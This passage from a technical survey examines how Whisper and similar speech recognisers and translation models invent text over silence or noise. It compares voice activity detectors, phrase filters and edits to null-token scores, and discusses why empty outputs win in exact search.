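Speech detectors are now a routine first stage. Xu and colleagues' system runs FireRedVAD, then identifies each segment's language, transcribes the segment and adds punctuation. Praat runs Silero just before Whisper. Zolkepli objects that external fixes, including detectors, are lost when a company serves Whisper with software that lacks Whisper's own decoding loop. This is true of thresholds built into the loop, but a detector that runs as a separate program doesn't depend on the loop, though it must be installed.

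### Cutting out the gaps or muting them

A program can use a speech detector's output to extract the speech regions and transcribe only those, or it can keep the recording at its full length and replace the non-speech parts with digital silence. Muting keeps every timestamp correct, but it can make fabrication worse.

Borodin and colleagues compared the two on 40 clips that contained 38.7 minutes of gaps, using the turbo version of Whisper:

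| Treatment of the gaps | Invented words per minute of gap | Deleted words | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 62.0 | 2.5% | 7.4% |
| Muted | 81.2 | 2.2% | 16.0% |
| Cut out | 4.7 | 0.3% | 4.5% |

Muting non-speech audio more than doubled WER, although deletions fell slightly, so the extra errors were inserted or substituted words. Cutting it out reduced invented text by over 90% and also recovered words that Whisper had dropped. Muting probably did worse because the recogniser still receives the recording in fixed windows, some of which are now completely silent, and Whisper invents text over silence. The two treatments are easy to confuse in code, and Borodin and colleagues had at first labelled the muted result as cutting. They also found that a detector compared well with edits to the null token.

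Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, give further evidence that silence can trigger hallucinations. They added stretches of silence to clips of speech that Whisper had transcribed correctly, and found loops or known invented phrases in 17.1% of the new transcripts. When they added noises instead, the figure was 21.1%.

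### Where a gate fails

Whether singing should count as speech depends partly on the application. FireRedVAD counts singing as voice and instrumental music as non-voice because its developers, Xu and colleagues, wanted to transcribe songs in user videos. In a meeting recorder, the same choice would send a ringtone with vocals to the recogniser. Xu and colleagues also offer a version that reports speech, singing and music separately. Letting music through often produces invented text, since whisper-large-v3 wrote words for 97% of Zolkepli's 600 music clips, though a few of those may contain singing.

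Background talk is harder to filter out because it is also speech, and a detector like TEN cannot tell which voice the user wants. In *Window Size Matters*, Kumar, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) mixed read English with nine kinds of noise and counted only the reader's words as speech. TEN's AUROC for telling speech frames from the rest was 0.92 across all the noises. With babble, the sound of many people talking, it was also 0.92 when the reader was 20 decibels louder than the crowd. It fell to 0.77 when the reader was 10 decibels louder, and to 0.51, close to chance, when the crowd was 5 decibels louder.

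An energy gate measures only loudness, so it works worst for quiet and distant speakers. Such gates are still common because they need very little compute. In the same test, loudness separated speech from noise fairly well within a typical file (AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.87), but less well when all files were pooled (about 0.76). Kumar and colleagues think this is because noise in a loud recording can be louder than speech in a quiet one. A fixed loudness threshold that works in one room can therefore remove speech in another.

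Frame length can also make a good detector perform badly. Silero's AUROC was 0.92 with 30-millisecond frames and 0.63 with 20-millisecond ones. The researchers had to pad the shorter frames with zeros, which probably contributed to the drop, so the low score reflects how they ran Silero more than what it can do.

Short replies can fall below the minimum segment length. A quick "yes" may last about a quarter of a second, and Praat by default discards segments of that length or less. This loss is serious if the "yes" was a patient's answer to whether they are allergic to penicillin. In the Apollo recordings, half of the speech segments were shorter than one second. Removing the minimum, as faster-whisper does, keeps short replies but also keeps clicks and coughs that score above the threshold.

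Barański and colleagues cut and joined 200 noise recordings into clips of several lengths, and whisper-large-v3 produced text for 52.1% of the one-second clips, 11.6% of the ten-second clips and 62.3% of the thirty-second clips. If a speech detector passes only one second of a slamming door, the model may therefore produce a sentence that it would not have produced from ten seconds of the same noise.

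In live use, nearly all the delay the gate adds comes from waiting to see whether the speaker has finished. Silero's developers report that each chunk takes less than a millisecond to process, but LiveKit waits for 0.55 seconds of silence before it treats a person's turn as finished. A shorter wait would cut people off when they pause to think. The padding before speech adds no delay, because the program can take it from audio it has already stored.

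A live detector also has less audio to use. FireRedVAD's offline version can use up to about 1.6 seconds of audio after each frame, but its streaming version cannot. The rates in the table above are for the offline version, so a live system may perform worse.

### Building a list of invented phrases

Some fabrication will get past any speech detector, and a phrase filter is a second defence that needs little computation. Barański and colleagues built one from the phrases Whisper tends to invent. They collected 301,317 files without speech, mostly from public sound collections, excluding anything tagged as containing voices or music. They also added noise and silence of various lengths. Whisper-large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of the files.

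"Thank you" made up 25% of the invented outputs and "thanks for watching" another 10%. But about a third of the invented outputs appeared only once in the experiment, and no list of known phrases could have anticipated those.

Deleting every phrase on the raw list would remove "so", "okay" and "the" from ordinary conversation. The researchers kept a phrase on the list only if it had appeared more than four times and a separate language model gave it a log probability below −10, which meant it was rare in English text. This rule kept "Thanks for watching", which scored −13.32, but excluded the most common hallucination, "Thank you", which scored −9.22. They called the resulting list a bag of hallucinations, and it has 294 phrases by Zolkepli's count.

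The cut-off is crude because a phrase's log probability is the sum of its words' log probabilities, so long phrases score low whatever they mean. "I'm not sure what I'm doing here" scored −28.97 and meets both conditions, but a patient with memory loss could easily say it.

The filter first removes loops, then deletes every phrase in the bag from the transcript. To test it, the researchers took 80 short clips of speech and added new noises before them, after them or both. The table gives WER when the noise did not overlap the speech:

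| Treatment | WER |
|---|---|
| None | 104.8% |
| WebRTC detector | 68.3% |
| Loop removal and phrase filter | 17.1% |
| Silero detector | 8.0% |
| Silero, then loop removal and filter | 6.5% |

Silero alone did better than the filter alone, and using both did best. The order was the same when noise overlapped the speech, at 10.8% with Silero, 21.1% with the filter and 9.4% with both.

The study also reports that the filter reduced detected hallucinations to 0.0%, but that figure means little because the researchers detected hallucinations by looking for loops and phrases in the bag, which the filter deletes. The WER figures are real evidence, though the test favours the filter. The researchers used a kind of noise known to provoke hallucinations, and people reading short sentences rarely say "thanks for watching", so the filter had few chances to delete words that were actually spoken.

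### Phrases that somebody really said

A filter also deletes listed phrases that people really said, so its value depends on how often they say them in the recordings being transcribed. Suppose a video company transcribes 100 clips in which the presenter says "thanks for watching" and 20 silent clips for which the recogniser wrongly outputs it. The filter removes the 20 errors but also deletes the phrase from the 100 clips where it was correct.

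A speech detector can usually distinguish phrases that were spoken from phrases the transcription model invented during silence. Suppose a known phrase appears in the transcripts of 100 clips where someone said it and 20 silent clips. If the filter deletes the phrase only where the detector finds no speech, and the detector misses speech in 4% of the spoken clips and wrongly reports it in 10% of the silent ones, the filter deletes 4 real phrases and 18 invented ones.

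Zolkepli reached a similar conclusion with a much larger list of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages, which later also supplied training data. On 4,421 clips in which a detector had found no speech, 53.6% of whisper-large-v3's outputs and 72.1% of the turbo version's exactly matched a listed phrase. On clips from the same collection that contained speech, roughly 18% to 22% of outputs matched. A match is therefore much stronger evidence of invented text when the detector has found no speech.

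If the detector is reliable, however, a simpler rule for such clips is to discard all the text, which would also remove the 46.4% of whisper-large-v3's outputs that are not on the list. The list is more useful when the detector's score is close to the threshold. In that case, a transcript that consists entirely of a listed phrase is probably invented, and any other transcript is worth keeping.

In Barański and colleagues' test, the filter also helped on audio that had passed the detector, lowering WER from 8.0% to 6.5%. The filter is most likely to delete real speech from such audio. They suggest checking each match by forced alignment, in which a second model tries to fit the sounds of the phrase to the recording. If the fit is poor, or some sounds would have to be implausibly long or short, the phrase is probably invented. The check takes extra computing and needs the original audio. Without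 it, a short list of phrases chosen for the job is safer than a general one. For example, a clinic can delete "subtitles by the Amara.org community" wherever it appears, because a doctor is very unlikely to say it.

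## The null token in speech recognisers

A voice activity detector is a separate model, but Whisper itself computes two scores that bear on whether anybody spoke, one for its no-speech token and one for its end-of-transcript token. A program can read both during ordinary decoding with almost no extra computation. OpenAI's software uses the no-speech score to skip silent stretches, and Borodin and colleagues tested in August 2026 what happens when a developer raises the end-of-transcript score.

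### Where the two tokens sit

Whisper's output begins with a start-of-transcript marker, followed by a slot for the language, a slot for the task (transcription or translation), and an optional marker that turns timestamps off. The text comes next, then an end-of-transcript marker.

The no-speech token belongs in the language slot, where the alternatives are 99 language tokens. The end-of-transcript token is an alternative to words from the first position after the preamble onward.

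In practice, the program that OpenAI (2022) released with the model fills in the language itself and never selects the no-speech token in its place. If the user doesn't name a language, the program detects one after setting the scores of all non-language tokens, including the no-speech token, to minus infinity. It therefore assigns a language even to a recording of an empty room. The program keeps the no-speech probability as a separate number.

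The default settings also block other ways to decline. They forbid end-of-transcript at the first text position, and they forbid brackets and musical notes, which subtitlers use for remarks such as "[music]". According to a comment in the code, the second ban is meant to keep out text that nobody spoke. When the audio is music, though, it also prevents the decoder from starting with an accurate description and leaves it with ordinary words.

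Borodin and colleagues found that lifting the ban on an early end-of-transcript token made no difference to unmodified Whisper, because the token would not have scored highest anyway. The ban matters a great deal once the model has been retrained to use that token. When they retrained Whisper tiny, the smallest version, to stop immediately over noise and tested it with the ban still on, its fabrication rate rose from 89% to 100%. A developer who saw only that result would conclude that the retraining had failed.

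### Whisper's skip rule

After decoding each 30-second window of a long recording, OpenAI's program looks at two numbers. One is the no-speech probability. The other is the average log-probability of the tokens that the decoder wrote:

L = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

L is 0 if the decoder was certain of every token, and −1 if its typical probability per token was about 37%.

The program discards the window's text if the no-speech probability is above 0.6, unless L is above −1. Four invented windows show how the two conditions combine:

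| No-speech probability | Average log-probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | −1.3 | skipped |
| 0.72 | −0.4 | text kept |
| 0.45 | −1.3 | text kept |
| 0.45 | −0.4 | text kept |

The second row is the troublesome one. Suppose the window is silent and the decoder has written "Thank you for watching". The no-speech probability of 0.72 is over the limit, so the program marks the window for skipping. But because −0.4 is above −1, it then removes the mark and prints the sentence.

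Invented text can easily get a high confidence score, because L averages over the whole text. Say the decoder gave "Thank" a probability of 35%, then "you" 95%, "for" 60%, "watching" 80% and end-of-transcript 85%. The average of the five logarithms is −0.40. Only the first choice, which determined whether anything was written, was very uncertain. The rest were fairly predictable from ordinary English usage. In a longer stock phrase, the first choice would count for even less of the average.

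The override is meant to keep speech from being discarded as silence. Radford and colleagues found that the no-speech probability alone did not reliably identify silent segments, and that combining it with L worked better. Adding the rule lowered Whisper's average WER on seven sets of long recordings from 10.6% to 10.2%. Those sets are largely talks, podcasts, interviews and earnings calls, so the result provides little evidence of how the rule performs on long recordings with almost no speech. The paper describes the rule, along with several others, as a workaround for the model's noisy predictions.

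Retries made the override easier to trigger. If L is below −1, or if the text compresses so well that it is probably a loop, the program decodes the window again with more randomness, up to five times. In the 2022 code, the skip rule used only the last attempt, so a silent window whose first transcript had a low L could get through if a later attempt happened to produce a high one.

A later version stopped retrying windows that looked silent, which caused a different fault. A loop can have a high L, since each repetition makes the next more predictable. The program would treat such a window as silence and not retry it, then keep the repeated text because its L was high. A correction co-written by Kim, in *Bugfix*, fixed this by counting a window as silent only if its text also fails the test on L.

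Invented text that the program keeps can affect the transcription of later windows, because the decoder normally receives the text of earlier windows as context. A skipped window adds nothing to that context.

A user can switch the override off by removing the limit on L. The program would then skip the window with a no-speech probability of 0.72 and an L of −0.4, but it would also skip quiet speech with a no-speech probability above 0.6 and would no longer retry low-confidence transcripts.

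These details still matter for anyone who runs the model. Mintlify documents a later version of the function with the same defaults, 0.6 and −1. Real Python describes Whisper as a legacy model in OpenAI's paid service, which now also offers newer transcription models, but people still run Whisper on their own machines with programs such as whisper.cpp and faster-whisper.

### Good rankings and wrong decisions

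Borodin and colleagues built a test set of 1,060 clips, none longer than 30 seconds. The 630 clips without speech contain digital silence, room tone, steady noise, sound events, street sounds or instrumental music. They excluded vocal music and categories that might contain words, such as children playing. The 430 speech clips are mostly difficult: 150 have altered speed, 120 have added noise, 100 have two or three people talking at once, and 60 are clean.

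The researchers first tested whether Whisper's decoder holds the information it would need to abstain. At each layer, the decoder represents its current position as a list of numbers called the hidden state. The researchers trained a probe, here a logistic regression, to distinguish speech clips from the rest using the hidden state at the first text position. Before the first decoder block, the probe did no better than chance, as expected, because no audio information has reached the hidden state by then. From the first block onward, it separated the two groups almost perfectly in all six sizes of Whisper, with an AUROC of 1.00.

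That result is less conclusive than it looks, because all the speech came from one collection, FLEURS, and the other sounds came from elsewhere. The probe was tested on held-out clips but not on held-out collections, so it may have partly learnt to recognise how FLEURS recordings sound. Shuffling the labels brought the probe's score down to 0.50, which rules out simple overfitting but not this possibility.

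The null-token scores needed no fitting. The table gives their AUROC at the first text position. An AUROC of 1 means that every non-speech clip scored higher than every speech clip. The last column gives the abstain margin at the same position, measured on the non-speech clips for which the model had written text.

| Whisper size | Fabrication rate | AUROC, no-speech | AUROC, end-of-transcript | Abstain margin |
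|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 94.9% | 0.953 | 0.977 | −6.4 |
| base | 99.7% | 0.963 | 0.840 | −6.2 |
| small | 96.2% | 0.878 | 0.835 | −7.8 |
| medium | 86.8% | 0.915 | 0.728 | −8.0 |
| turbo | 74.3% | 0.988 | 0.995 | −4.6 |
| large-v3 | 77.0% | 0.814 | 0.999 | −4.9 |

Whisper large-v3's end-of-transcript score separates clips with speech from clips without it almost without error, yet the model wrote words for 77.0% of the clips with no speech. The score is higher over noise than over speech, but it is usually still lower than the best word's score. A margin of −4.9 means the best word was about 130 times as probable as stopping.

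Fabrication rates depend on the test set. The same model wrote text for only 40.3% of the files that Barański and colleagues collected. The medium model wrote nothing for any of the digital silence or room tone here, but it wrote text for 99% or 100% of the clips in each of the three noise categories, so a test on silence alone would have given it a perfect score.

It is still unclear why the token scores so low. Borodin and colleagues don't claim to know, but they found that training on a larger share of non-speech tends to raise the margin, which is consistent with the scarcity of empty targets in Whisper's training data.

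### Three ways to raise the score

The decoder calculates each token's logit by multiplying the hidden state, h, by a row of numbers that belongs to that token, w, and adding up the products:

ℓ(null token) = w · h

Borodin and colleagues changed this score in three ways and left the rest of the model alone.

**A constant bias** adds the same number to the logit every time:

ℓ′ = w · h + b

With a bias of b, the decoder abstains at the first position wherever the original margin is above −b. If b = 5, a noisy clip at −4.9 gives an empty transcript and a clear sentence at −12 is still transcribed, but a mumbled sentence at −4 is lost too. The bias moves the cut-off without improving the ranking of the clips.

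**The analytic row graft** adds a multiple of a direction, d, to the token's row:

ℓ′ = (w + λd) · h = w · h + λ(d · h)

The increase now depends on the hidden state. A logistic regression supplies d, after learning to distinguish states where the model ought to stop (non-speech at the first position, and the true ends of sentences) from states in the middle of speech. The researchers then calculate how large λ has to be. For a non-speech clip with margin m, the null token wins if

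λ > −m ÷ (d · h)

as long as d · h is positive. If m is −4.9 and d · h is 7, λ must exceed 0.7. Speech clips set upper limits in the same way, since too large a λ would cut off real words. For Whisper small the allowed range ran from 0.53 to 10.91, and the researchers took the geometric mean, about 2.4. All the speech used to set the limits was clean, so the range offers no guarantee for noisy speech.

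**The trained row** comes from ordinary gradient training that changes only w, which in Whisper small holds 768 of the model's 242 million parameters. Half the training examples were noise or silence with an empty target, and half were clean speech with its transcript. Training ran for 400 steps, but the results below come from the version saved at step 50.

They also tried a shortcut, moving the end-of-transcript row towards the no-speech token's row, but it failed in all six sizes. The changes that training made to the end-of-transcript row resembled the no-speech row little more than random changes would. Both tokens carry information about silence, but a developer can't substitute one for the other.

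The trained row looked excellent if judged only by fabrication and clean speech. It cut fabrication to zero or nearly zero in every model size. WER on clean speech stayed the same in four sizes and rose in large-v3 (2.41% to 2.47%) and turbo (2.69% to 3.59%). The graft left fabrication rates between 0.3% and 8.4% and was less predictable. In medium, it more than doubled WER on clean speech, from 2.88% to 7.60%.

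### The edits against separate gates

Results were much worse on the 430 speech clips. Borodin and colleagues compared the edits with four gates on Whisper small, setting each gate's threshold so that it rejected at most 10% of the speech clips. The state gate in the table applies a logistic-regression detector to the frozen hidden state and returns nothing if the detector's output passes a threshold.

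| Method | Fabrication rate | Speech clips rejected or emptied |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 96.2% | 0.0% |
| State gate | 0.0% | at most 10% |
| FireRedVAD | 1.3% | at most 10% |
| No-speech probability | 4.3% | at most 10% |
| End-of-transcript margin | 89.8% | at most 10% |
| Constant bias, b = 5 | 24.3% | 7.4% |
| Analytic row graft, λ = 2 | 0.0% | 35.6% |
| Trained row | 0.2% | 67.7% |

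With the trained row, the recogniser returned empty transcripts for two thirds of the clips that contained speech. The bias was the only edit that stayed within the 10% limit, and it let through many times as much fabricated text as three of the gates did.

FireRedVAD's 1.3% may be better evidence than the state gate's 0.0%, because the state gate depends on a regression fitted to labelled hidden states from this model, while FireRedVAD was ready-made. In both cases the researchers chose the threshold on the same clips they reported, which makes the result look better than it should.

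The 4.3% for the no-speech probability is encouraging for anyone who runs Whisper, because the model already produces this score. Radford and colleagues found that the score is not enough alone, but they were working on long recordings, where a window can hold a few words and a long pause. Here each clip was either speech or not, and the researchers could set the threshold to suit the clips. The comparison also leaves out the stock rule with its override, so the 4.3% doesn't measure how well OpenAI's program performs by default.

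Two of the fabrication rates are hard to reconcile. A bias of 5 should abstain on exactly the clips whose end-of-transcript margin is above −5, and it left 24.3% fabrication. A gate that thresholds the same margin should be able to match that, but its rate in the table is 89.8%. The bias also acts at later positions, so it may have ended some outputs after only a full stop, which the scoring would count as empty. That seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, so the 89.8% is best treated with caution.

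### The held-out test

The researchers had examined those 1,060 clips repeatedly while developing their methods. For a fairer test, they fixed every setting, then ran Whisper small once on 300 new clips without speech and 300 with it. None of the new clips shared a recording or speaker with the clips used for fitting.

The trained row cut the fabrication rate from 91.7% to 3.3%, but raised the number of deleted words from 1.58 to 33.05 per minute of speech. At an ordinary rate of around 150 words a minute, that is more than a fifth of what people said.

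The losses were very uneven. The trained row returned nothing for 8.0% of clean speech clips, 42.7% of clips with a low signal-to-noise ratio (loud noise relative to the voice), and 38.7% of clips with accented speech. A clinic that tested the model only on clear recordings of native speakers would have missed most of the damage, and patients with accents would have been disproportionately likely to go untranscribed. Borodin and colleagues advise against using the row at this setting. They report group rates only for the trained row, so the study doesn't show whether the bias works any better for accented speakers.

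The next table applies the weighted cost introduced earlier, C = F + kD, to the held-out clips. F is invented words per minute of non-speech, D is deleted words per minute of speech, and k is the weight of a deleted word.

| Whisper small | Unmodified | Bias, b = 5 | Bias, b = 6 | Trained row | Analytic row graft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 32.5 | 10.1 | 6.4 | 4.3 | 35.4 |
| D | 1.6 | 17.6 | 34.6 | 33.0 | 17.4 |
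| Cost at k = 0.5 | 33.3 | 18.9 | 23.7 | 20.8 | 44.1 |
| Cost at k = 1 | 34.1 | 27.7 | 41.0 | 37.3 | 52.8 |
| Cost at k = 2 | 35.7 | 45.3 | 75.8 | 70.4 | 70.1 |
| Cost at k = 5 | 40.4 | 98.0 | 179.9 | 169.5 | 122.1 |
| Cost at k = 10 | 48.3 | 185.7 | 353.6 | 334.8 | 208.8 |

The bias of 5 is cheaper than the unmodified model when

10.1 + 17.6k < 32.5 + 1.6k

which simplifies to 16.0k < 22.4, or k below 1.4. If a deleted word counts for more than about 1.4 invented ones, it is better to leave Whisper as it is. The trained row beats the unmodified model only below about 0.9, and it isn't the cheapest version at any of the five weights.

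The graft invented and deleted more words than the unmodified model. It had removed all the fabrication on the earlier clips, so that improvement evidently didn't carry over to new recordings. The results are also sensitive to the bias. Raising it from 5 to 6 reduced invented words by 3.7 a minute but increased deleted words by 17.

In some uses, k is below 1.4. If a monitoring system picks up nine minutes of background sound for each minute of speech, and a lost word does five times the harm of an invented one, then k is 5 ÷ 9, or about 0.56, and the bias is well worth having. In a dictation program, where someone is speaking nearly all the time, k would be far above 1.4.

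The study doesn't report how much the costs might vary from sample to sample, so the crossover of 1.4 is approximate. The held-out test also omitted the gates, including FireRedVAD, which might well have beaten every version in the table, as it did on the earlier clips.

The effect varies with model size in ways that are hard to predict. On 100 clips of spontaneous English from the development work, the trained row left no transcripts empty with medium, 25 with large-v3 and 27 with turbo. The same edit slightly improved turbo's WER on a set of earnings calls, from 13.8% to 13.4%, so that test alone would not have revealed the problem.

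A row trained on English also failed to transfer reliably to other languages, so Borodin and colleagues fitted a multilingual row and tested it in 15 languages. Average fabrication fell from 81.8% to 8.3% with large-v3 and from 77.6% to 5.8% with turbo, and neither model lost any speech clips in the median language. These are the best results for any edited row in the study. Medium reached 0.3%, but only by returning nothing for 84.2% of speech in the median language, although the English row had emptied none of medium's spontaneous clips.

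### Canary and OWSM

Canary-1B and OWSM v3.1 have the same kind of decoder as Whisper. Borodin and colleagues added a bias to both and tested each on 150 clips without speech and 60 with speech.

Canary responded almost ideally. A bias of 8 took its fabrication rate from 79.3% to 0.0%, and WER hardly moved (7.02% before, 6.94% after). OWSM's fabrication fell from 90.7% to 1.3% at a bias of 10, but its WER rose from 8.19% to 20.9%. Smaller doses were gentler:

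| Bias on OWSM | 0 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication rate | 90.7% | 72.7% | 58.0% | 16.7% | 4.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| WER | 8.19% | 8.19% | 8.92% | 9.43% | 12.79% | 20.91% | 48.76% |

A developer could reasonably stop at 8, which removes about four fifths of the fabrication and adds 1.2 points to WER. Removing the last few cases raises WER much more.

At the first position, the null token's AUROC was 1.000 for Canary and 0.998 for OWSM, so ranking quality doesn't explain the contrast. OWSM's trouble probably comes later in the sentence, because the bias applies at every position and OWSM begins to break off in the middle of real speech as the bias increases. If so, restricting the bias to the first position might avoid much of the harm, though the study doesn't report such a test. Translation models have the same weakness, since raising the end-of-sentence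 score shortens legitimate translations.

Since an output is empty when the margin exceeds −b, a developer can log the margins once and estimate the effect of any bias without decoding again. The researchers used this to predict the bias at which missed and false abstentions would balance. The prediction was right for Canary (8) and close for OWSM (10 predicted, 9 measured). However, they chose each bias and reported its results on the same clips, only 60 of which contained speech, so Canary's clean result needs repeating on other audio.

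### The blank symbol is something else

Two other families of recogniser, CTC and RNN-T, have a symbol called the blank. It resembles a null token but does a different job.

A CTC (connectionist temporal classification) recogniser labels every short frame of audio with a letter, a piece of a word or a blank. A fixed procedure then merges repeated labels and deletes the blanks. Writing the blank as a dash, the labels

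– h h – e l l – l o o –

become "hello". The blank between the two groups of "l" is what keeps the double letter from merging into one. An RNN-T (recurrent neural network transducer) recogniser can write several labels for one frame, and its blank means that it has finished with this frame and should move to the next.

In both families, the blank means that there is nothing new to write at this moment. It is common throughout ordinary speech and doesn't end the transcript. Given a silent clip, a CTC recogniser produces a row of blanks, and deleting them leaves an empty transcript. For Whisper to produce an empty transcript, it has to predict end-of-transcript over every other token in its vocabulary at the first step, where that token is rare.

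Borodin and colleagues tested five CTC and two RNN-T recognisers, and all seven produced no text for any clip of digital silence or room tone. Their fabrication rates across all the non-speech clips ranged from 1.9% to 61.4%, compared with 74.3% to 99.7% for the Whisper models. The text that the CTC and RNN-T recognisers fabricated was usually a short fragment, which a reader is less likely to believe than a fluent sentence.

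Music was harder, and HuBERT-large, the CTC recogniser with the 61.4% rate, produced text for every music clip. Conformer-RNN-T, the best of the seven, produced none for any of them. Its WER on LibriSpeech was also lower than that of whisper-large-v3, at 1.65% compared with 2.02%. For clear English, choosing a different recogniser may therefore be simpler than repairing Whisper, though a good LibriSpeech score is weak evidence of how well a recogniser handles accents or a noisy street.

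Adding a bias to the blank also reduces fabrication, but it has a different drawback because it makes every frame a little less likely to yield a letter. A bias of 2 lowered the fabrication rate of the CTC model WavLM from 36.2% to 14.0% and raised its WER from 9.15% to 10.77%. For Emformer, an RNN-T model, a bias of 4 lowered the fabrication rate from 24.8% to 7.3% and raised WER from 7.13% to 8.14%. Further training on a mixture of speech and non-speech worked better for wav2vec2-large, cutting its fabrication rate from 14.4% to 0.8% with no change in WER. The same training more than doubled HuBERT's WER, so no single remedy was safest for all the models.

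### Long recordings and invention inside speech

The edits do badly on long recordings. In the experiment described earlier, where turbo transcribed 40 clips with gaps between the speech, the trained row lowered invented text from 62.0 to 27.6 words per minute of gap, but raised deletions from 2.5% to 14.5% and WER from 7.4% to 21.1%. Cutting out the gaps with a voice activity detector did better on all three measures.

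To find the cause, Borodin and colleagues fed each model its own invented transcripts and recorded the margin at successive positions. With the trained row, turbo's margin was +12.0 at the first position, +2.2 at position 10 and −0.8 at position 30. For large-v3, it fell from +9.8 to −4.8. The edit has a strong effect at the start of a transcript that then fades, so it can more easily prevent an invented transcript from starting than stop one already under way.

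The study also does not cover invented text mixed with real speech, such as the "Thank you for watching!" that Whisper added to the sentence about Cinderella. An empty transcript would be wrong there because the speaker did say something. The model would have to choose the null token exactly where the speech ends, and a score that makes the token more likely at every point may cut off the speaker.

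The held-out test contains no spontaneous speech because the recordings the researchers had planned to use were unavailable. They used only greedy decoding, so the effect of the edits under beam search is unknown. Beam search keeps several candidate transcripts at once, and Radford and colleagues used it to transcribe long recordings with Whisper.

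## Translation: empty outputs and quality scores

Two findings about the end-of-sentence token, which is the null token of translation models, seem to conflict. For many ordinary sentences, the model gives the empty translation a higher probability than any other. But when the source is meaningless, such as a string of random characters, the model may still write words. The way programs search for a translation explains both, and also determines which of the model's probabilities can show that a source has no message.

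### Empty translations that beam search hides

A model scores a whole translation by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

ln P(translation) = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ + ln p(end)

Every term is below zero, so each extra token lowers the total. The empty translation has only the last term.

No program can score every possible translation, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more sequences of up to 20 tokens than there are atoms in the observable universe. Most programs therefore use greedy decoding or beam search, which keeps only the best few partial translations at each length.

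Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a program that is slower than beam search but always finds the most probable translation. It starts with the score of the translation that beam search found, then works through the alternatives, dropping each partial translation once its score falls below that of the best complete one so far. Dropping these is safe because further tokens can only lower a score. They ran the program on 2,169 English sentences from WMT15, a standard test set, using an English–German model. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

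| Search method | BLEU | Most probable translation missed | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0.0% |
| Beam search, 10 candidates | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0.0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.0% | 51.8% |

The exact search found the most probable translation of each sentence, but for over half of them this was the empty string, which is useless as a translation. Beam search avoided this only because it missed the empty translation. At the first step it keeps only the ten best first tokens, and the empty translation usually ranks far below them. The search then drops it without comparing it with a finished translation, whose total probability may be even lower.

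*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) reports the probabilities that MarianMT, a small open translation model, gave to possible translations of a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand. The empty string had a log-probability of −7.91, or about 1 in 2,700. The best 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", had a log-probability of −9.60, or about 1 in 15,000. The empty string was the most probable single output, but sampling outputs according to their probabilities would return it only about once in 2,700 tries.

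Stahlberg and Byrne found the same problem in three other models, where the empty translation was the most probable one for between 25.8% and 47.7% of sentences. For sentences longer than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was nearly always empty.

Requiring translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source did not solve the length problem, because many of the most probable translations were still less than half as long as the source. Dividing each score by the translation's length, a common correction, restored normal lengths. But on the sentences where exact search could be run with this correction, it reached a BLEU of 36.4, slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search without the correction.

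### Why the empty string comes out on top

One cause is label smoothing, a training method that discourages overconfidence. Ordinary training pushes the probability of each correct token towards 1. Label smoothing lowers that target, typically to 0.9, and divides the remainder among the other tokens in the vocabulary.

In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) found that smoothing lowered a German–English model's average log-probability for a correct token from −0.40 to −0.51. The table shows the result for a 20-token translation.

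| Training | 20-token translation | Empty translation | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without smoothing | 20 × −0.40 = −8.0 | −8.94 | the translation |
| With smoothing | 20 × −0.51 = −10.2 | −9.41 | the empty string |

The loss compounds with length. If each token keeps 95% of its probability, a 60-token translation keeps only about 5% (0.95⁶⁰), while the empty translation keeps 95% because it has only one token.

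Smoothing is not the main cause, though. Shi and colleagues used a beam of 512 candidates, wide enough to keep many empty translations. With smoothing, 52.5% of 200 outputs were empty, compared with 43.0% without it.

They traced much of the rest to the end token itself. Their training data contained no empty translations, so the end token should have been among the least likely first tokens, but it was nearly 4,000 times as probable as the least likely one. They attribute this to sentences of every length ending with the same token. The model learns one set of weights for that token, so raising its probability at ordinary sentence endings also raises it somewhat at positions where no training sentence ended.

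Models assign more probability to empty translations when a translation's length is hard to predict from the length of its source. One experiment tested this by removing English–German training pairs with unusual lengths, keeping only the most common half of the target lengths for each source length. This reduced empty outputs from 42.5% to 1.0% in models without smoothing.

Shi and colleagues also tried giving each length its own end token, so that a translation of seven tokens could stop only with the token for seven. Empty outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5% for German–English and to 2.0% for English–German. An unexplored advantage of this design for abstention is that the token for length zero could serve as a dedicated null token. The model would need some empty targets to learn when to use it, but Shi and colleagues had removed them all.

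Yoshida and colleagues argue that the problem would remain even in a perfect model. A sentence usually has many good translations, which have to share the probability, while there is only one empty string. Suppose a source has N equally good translations, and a share ε of such sources in the training data come with an empty target by mistake. A perfect model gives the empty string a probability of ε and each good translation (1 − ε) ÷ N. The empty string is on top if

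ε > 1 ÷ (N + 1)

A sentence with ten places where three wordings would do equally well has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, equally good translations. Because the probability is split among so many, one training example in 59,000 with an empty translation can be enough to make the empty output more probable than any single good translation.

This argument can't explain the German–English result by itself, because the training data for that model had no empty targets. But it does explain why a little probability leaked to the empty output is enough to make it the most probable one. Yoshida and colleagues also found the predicted pattern in language models. For LLaMA-7B, which wasn't trained to follow instructions, the most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts, and the exceptions were mostly factual questions with a single answer. For two versions tuned on complete responses, the rates were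 16% and 7.7%.

### Searching only among usable translations

The remedy Yoshida and colleagues propose is to look for the most probable output that has some required property, such as a given length or not being degenerate (empty, repetitive or a copy of the prompt):

y* = argmax P(y | source, y has the property)

With length as the property, exact search found fluent and relevant translations, provided the required length was long enough for a full sentence. The search was too slow beyond 12 tokens. For longer texts they used beam search and trained a classifier to estimate, from a partial translation, the chance that the finished one will have the property. The program then ranks partial translations by

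ln P(partial translation) + ln P(property | partial translation)

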